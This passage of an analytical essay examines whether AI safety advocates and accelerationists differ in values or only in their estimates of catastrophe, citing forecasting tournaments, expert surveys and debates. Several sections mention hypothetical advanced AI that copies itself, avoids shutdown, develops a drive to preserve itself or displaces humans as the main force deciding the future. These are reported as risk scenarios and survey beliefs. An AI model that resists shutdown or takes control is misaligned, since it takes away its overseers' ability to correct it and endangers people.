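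Meta's open release of its models is weak evidence of conviction, because its reasons were also commercial. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business and that he did not want to depend on a competitor's technology. The licence also required rival platforms with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission to use the models. In July 2025, as Meta began to spend heavily on superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly.

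## Whether the camps disagree about more than the odds of disaster

A company can give up billions of dollars to delay superintelligence and still hope to build it one day. Such sacrifices therefore can't confirm or refute Torres's main claim, which is about what the two camps hope for. Torres ends the Truthdig essay by predicting that if the camps resolved their disagreement about risk, they would be "lovers holding hands skipping into the utopian sunset". If Torres is right, anyone in either camp who reversed their estimate of the risk should also change sides.

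### Swapping the estimates

Let never building AGI be worth 0. AGI that goes well is worth G, and a catastrophe costs L. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at p should prefer building AGI to never building it if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which is the same as

p < G / (G + L).

If a catastrophe would be four times as bad as success would be good, building AGI is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below 20%. A safety advocate who puts the risk at 25% would therefore oppose building it, and an accelerationist who puts it at 1% would support it. If they differ only in valence, they agree on how good success would be and how bad a catastrophe would be, so they would switch sides if they swapped risk estimates.

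Swapping risk estimates would not work if the two camps wanted different things. Someone who thinks people should go on running the world, however kind the machines are, has a G of zero or less, so no estimate of the risk could persuade her to build AGI. Nor could any estimate persuade someone to stop if he doesn't mind machines replacing people, because he doesn't see human extinction as a loss.

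The camps could also agree about p, G and L and still want opposite laws because they disagree about how much harm waiting does. Suppose 30 years of research would cut the risk from 5% to 1%. With G at 1 and L at 4, that reduction is worth 0.04 × 5, or 0.2. A longtermist who thinks in millions of years gives little weight to a 30-year delay, so she waits. Andreessen counts the people who would die during the delay from diseases that AI might have cured. If he puts that loss at more than a fifth of what AGI could bring, he builds now. Their disagreement about timing, which Torres said in 2026 was the only difference between the two sides, may therefore rest on whose lives matter most.

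People don't have a single probability of disaster. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* criticises the habit of reducing the danger to one figure, called p(doom), and uses a die to explain why. In its example, you know that between one and four faces of the die have a star. If asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you could reasonably say 1/6, but if asked whether one could come up, you might say 4/6. Two people who know the same things about AI could therefore give very different figures, and one who adopted the other's figure might only be answering a different question.

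Few prominent people have changed their estimates enough to test Torres's prediction. Yudkowsky's early change of mind fits it. Altman also fits, since he sounded more hopeful and asked for lighter rules between 2023 and 2025, but his company's profits explain that just as well. No well-known accelerationist appears to have become convinced that AGI is deadly. Researchers have instead tried to change people's estimates by argument.

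### What was left after months of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament between specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The two groups talked for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

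In April and May 2023 some of the same researchers tried again with a smaller group, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) recounts. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worrier 31. Their median forecasts were:

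| Question | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force deciding the future | 2045 | 2450 |

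About four fifths of the original gap remained, and not all of the narrowing was due to argument. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics' underlying assumption was that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after cleverer humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap in their estimates of disaster, since each group could summarise the other's case well.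 Different expectations for the next few years don't explain it either. The best question they found, whether outside evaluators would catch an AI with abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030, would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

The sceptics expected AI to outdo people at most intellectual work this century, but they thought people would stay in charge for about 400 years longer than the worried group did. This is evidence against the idea that the two sides have the same picture of the future and disagree only about whether it will turn out well.

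The sceptics weren't accelerationists, though, and their answers show that a low estimate of the risk doesn't turn someone into one. One thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same policy as a 25% chance. Others found their own group's figures worryingly high. Verdon's estimate of "zero or near zero" is close to the sceptics' 0.12%, yet he opposes regulation, so something besides the odds must explain his politics.

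Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, is a similar case. In a late 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, transcribed in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he put the chance of doom at 0.01%. He later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he thinks the concept unserious. Much of his case against a ban on superintelligence didn't depend on that number. He argued that any legal definition of superintelligence would also outlaw systems people would want. He also thought nobody could learn whether such a system was safe without building much of it, so a ban would hand the research to one approved group, perhaps a global cartel, which might itself be dangerous.

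Someone who put the risk at 10% could make all the same objections. But Ball said he thought Tegmark's disasters were possible but less likely, so a much higher estimate might persuade him to put up with the cartel.

The odds also depend on the policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt. The camps disagree about how fast AI should advance, so they can't settle on a single estimate of the risk before choosing a speed.

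### Causes, forecasts and values

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, searched for value conflicts directly. They used three language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026, including premises the speakers left unspoken. On existential risk, they paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and found 7,526 contradictory pairs. They then looked for the root disagreements in each pair, the ones that would remain even if everything else were settled.

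About 40% of the roots of disagreement concerned causes, such as whether many good AIs could contain a bad one. Another 26% concerned forecasts, and 19% concerned present facts. Only 11% concerned values, which made up a larger share of the speakers' premises. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, agreed about the current state of the technology, and both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed mainly about how fast AI would gain new abilities and whether people could recover from its failures. The method can detect disputes over values, which accounted for about a third of the disagreements in arguments about AI companions.

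This supports Torres on aims and undermines the strict thesis on everything else. The optimists' most common argument was that no credible path to superintelligence exists in the near future. Someone who argues this thinks the pessimists' account is wrong, rather than accepting it and feeling more hopeful about it.

But a podcast is a poor place to look for people who would be content to see humanity replaced, since few guests would volunteer that view to millions of listeners. Koçak and colleagues also sorted speakers by optimism rather than by camp, so a guest who was cheerful about the risk but still wanted strict laws would have counted as an optimist.

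Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI and found two clusters of belief. People in the first cluster, whose views are close to Andreessen's, see AI as a tool, think catastrophic risks are overstated and believe people can always switch off a misbehaving system. People in the second, whose views are close to Yudkowsky's, see AI as more like a species and believe advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves.

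The clusters also correlated with when, if ever, people wanted AGI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the claim that we can always turn AIs off, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. We would expect this if beliefs about danger drive views on policy, although people may also choose beliefs that suit their wishes. A short reading about AI risk hardly changed anyone's answers.

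Only about one in ten invitees took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship. Field's averages for these researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions.

### Four kinds of ban and a race

Most of those safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". They were also more likely than other respondents to think that some AIs might have welfare. Both answers fit Torres's account, though caring whether an AI suffers is very different from wanting AIs to replace humans.

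Safety advocates' ultimate aims tell us more than their present demands, because people with very different aims can support the same pause.

| Aim | Would its supporters build a superintelligence they knew to be safe? | Can the two-faces thesis absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
| A race that careful builders win | Yes, as soon as possible | Easily |
| A ban until scientists agree that it is safe | Yes, later | Yes |
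| A ban until it is safe and the public wants it | Only if the public agreed | Mostly |
| A permanent ban because nobody could ever show that it is safe | Perhaps, but they expect never to face the choice | Yes |
| A permanent ban even if it were safe | No | No |

Torres can most easily explain the careful racers, Tegmark's Camp A. They differ from accelerationists mainly over who should win the race and how much testing the winner should do first.

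The reason for a permanent ban, the apparent opposite extreme, matters more than its length. Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine, because it would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of errors for a century or more. If he is right, a ban that lasts until scientists agree on safety will never end. Someone could accept his argument and still regret that humanity would have to do without a galaxy full of happy minds.

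The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence requires both proof of safety and strong public support before the ban is lifted. As worded, the ban would remain if engineers solved every technical problem but voters still opposed superintelligence. Fear of extinction can't explain the requirement for public support. But a longtermist gave up little by accepting it, since they could be confident that voters would support superintelligence once it was safe.

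In his debate with Ball, Tegmark said he would write the ban into law without defining superintelligence. Companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a system's harms were acceptable and that they could control it, much as drug companies have to run clinical trials. This is a licensing system with a very high standard, and a company that met the standard could sell its product. So although Tegmark organised the call for a prohibition, his proposal is, on paper, compatible with the two-faces thesis.

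### Accelerationists about everything else

Two remarks are the best evidence that safety advocates would change sides. Rob Bensinger joked that doomers are e/acc about all but a few terrible technologies, and Emmett Shear said that his only exception is human-level AI. If Shear means it, a proof that AGI was safe would remove the exception.

Both men had reason to exaggerate, since safety advocates who argue with technologists like to show that they aren't Luddites. Accepting all of e/acc except AGI also leaves out its main project, because Verdon's followers think AGI is probably the best way to climb the Kardashev scale. And even in the joke, the doomers' exceptions weren't all about extinction, since the list Bensinger endorsed included authoritarian surveillance, which threatens people's freedom more than their survival.

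Still, the remarks fit the prediction that the camps agree about housing, nuclear power and medicine, which the eight policy issues couldn't test. They probably describe the movement's older core in San Francisco fairly well, but they can't describe Steve Bannon or the trade unions that have since joined its campaigns.

Tegmark is a better counterexample. He is enthusiastic about self-driving cars and about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to the debate's introduction, he doesn't want an autonomous "digital species" designed to replace people. If he wants to avoid that for its own sake and not only as a precaution, his G for superintelligence is low, and good news about safety might not change his mind. But he usually argues from danger, and he told Ball there was no guarantee that a more capable species would work out well for us. He hasn't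 had to say what he would want if there were such a guarantee.

On the accelerationist side, Verdon's statements support both views. He has said that he and the effective altruists have different "things we're optimizing for", but in the same interview he said that they diverged mainly over whether AI would lead to doom. Torres also connects e/acc with Nick Land, a far-right philosopher who has written about the "disintegration of the human species", but Land presents this as inevitable, which does not show that he wants it.

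One quarrel among AGI's funders was openly about aims. Metz and colleagues reported that at a party in 2015 Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring people to future digital minds. They had been close friends, and Musk later called the insult the last straw. Yet Musk has also called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy" and talks, as Verdon does, of preserving the light of consciousness. Torres could fairly put both Musk and Page in the TESCREAL bundle, but they fell out over whether it mattered if humans were replaced.

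### When a disagreement about facts is deep

People who think the divide is real can reply that it doesn't need to be about values. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion for her son and the doctor who wants to give him one both want what is best for the boy. They are still on opposite sides, because they disagree about a fact, whether God has forbidden transfusions, and the boy's life may depend on who is right.

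The adversarial collaboration strengthens this reply. The participants' disagreement about AI persisted through eight weeks of good-faith argument because it rested on general habits of thought, such as how far to trust a long chain of reasoning. These habits also shape a person's beliefs about many other subjects, so it seems reasonable to call them part of a worldview.

But opposed laws are a poor measure of how deep a disagreement goes. Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on the forecast wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Kokotajlo's side thought superintelligence might arrive within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to still be better than the best AIs at many jobs in 50 years.

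Both sides still wanted independent audits, whistleblower protections, and a rule against giving AI control of critical systems. Some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years at a two-day workshop and were surprised to find none. If supporting the same laws meant sharing an ideology, these five would be closer to one another than Tegmark is to many of the researchers who signed the 2023 extinction statement with him.

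### What "ideology" means

Whether the two camps have different ideologies depends on what "ideology" means. Brennan's comparison with Republicans and Democrats uses the word for the premises that make an argument possible. The leaders of both camps share an ideology in that sense, since they couldn't argue over who should inherit the stars without assuming that someone might. Converse's "constraint" suggests another meaning, a set of beliefs that predict each other. By that definition, Field's two clusters look like two ideologies, though some of the correlations within them are modest. If the word means a person's final aims, the answer varies by individual, and Page and Musk are on different sides. If it means a programme for government, the camps have opposing ideologies.

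Torres is mostly comparing the camps' premises and final aims, while Andreessen, who lists safety advocates' ideas among the enemies of technology, is mostly comparing their programmes, so they can both be right. The definition of the real-divide view adds to the confusion because it requires only beliefs that lead to opposed policies. The view can therefore be true even if everyone in both camps has the same final aims. Only the stricter version, which says that their aims differ, contradicts Torres.

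How close two positions look also depends on the observer's own position. Brennan quotes Torres as wanting "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", along with lower birth rates and an end to economic growth. To someone with those views, everyone who hopes for growth and new inventions will look roughly alike, including most governments and most voters. Torres's description of the camps also includes narrower features, such as digital people and the settlement of space, and it is more useful when it sticks to them.

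Fear of extinction is too common to be one of those narrow features. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, in which 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed the following year, though they were presumably more likely to have met a longtermist.
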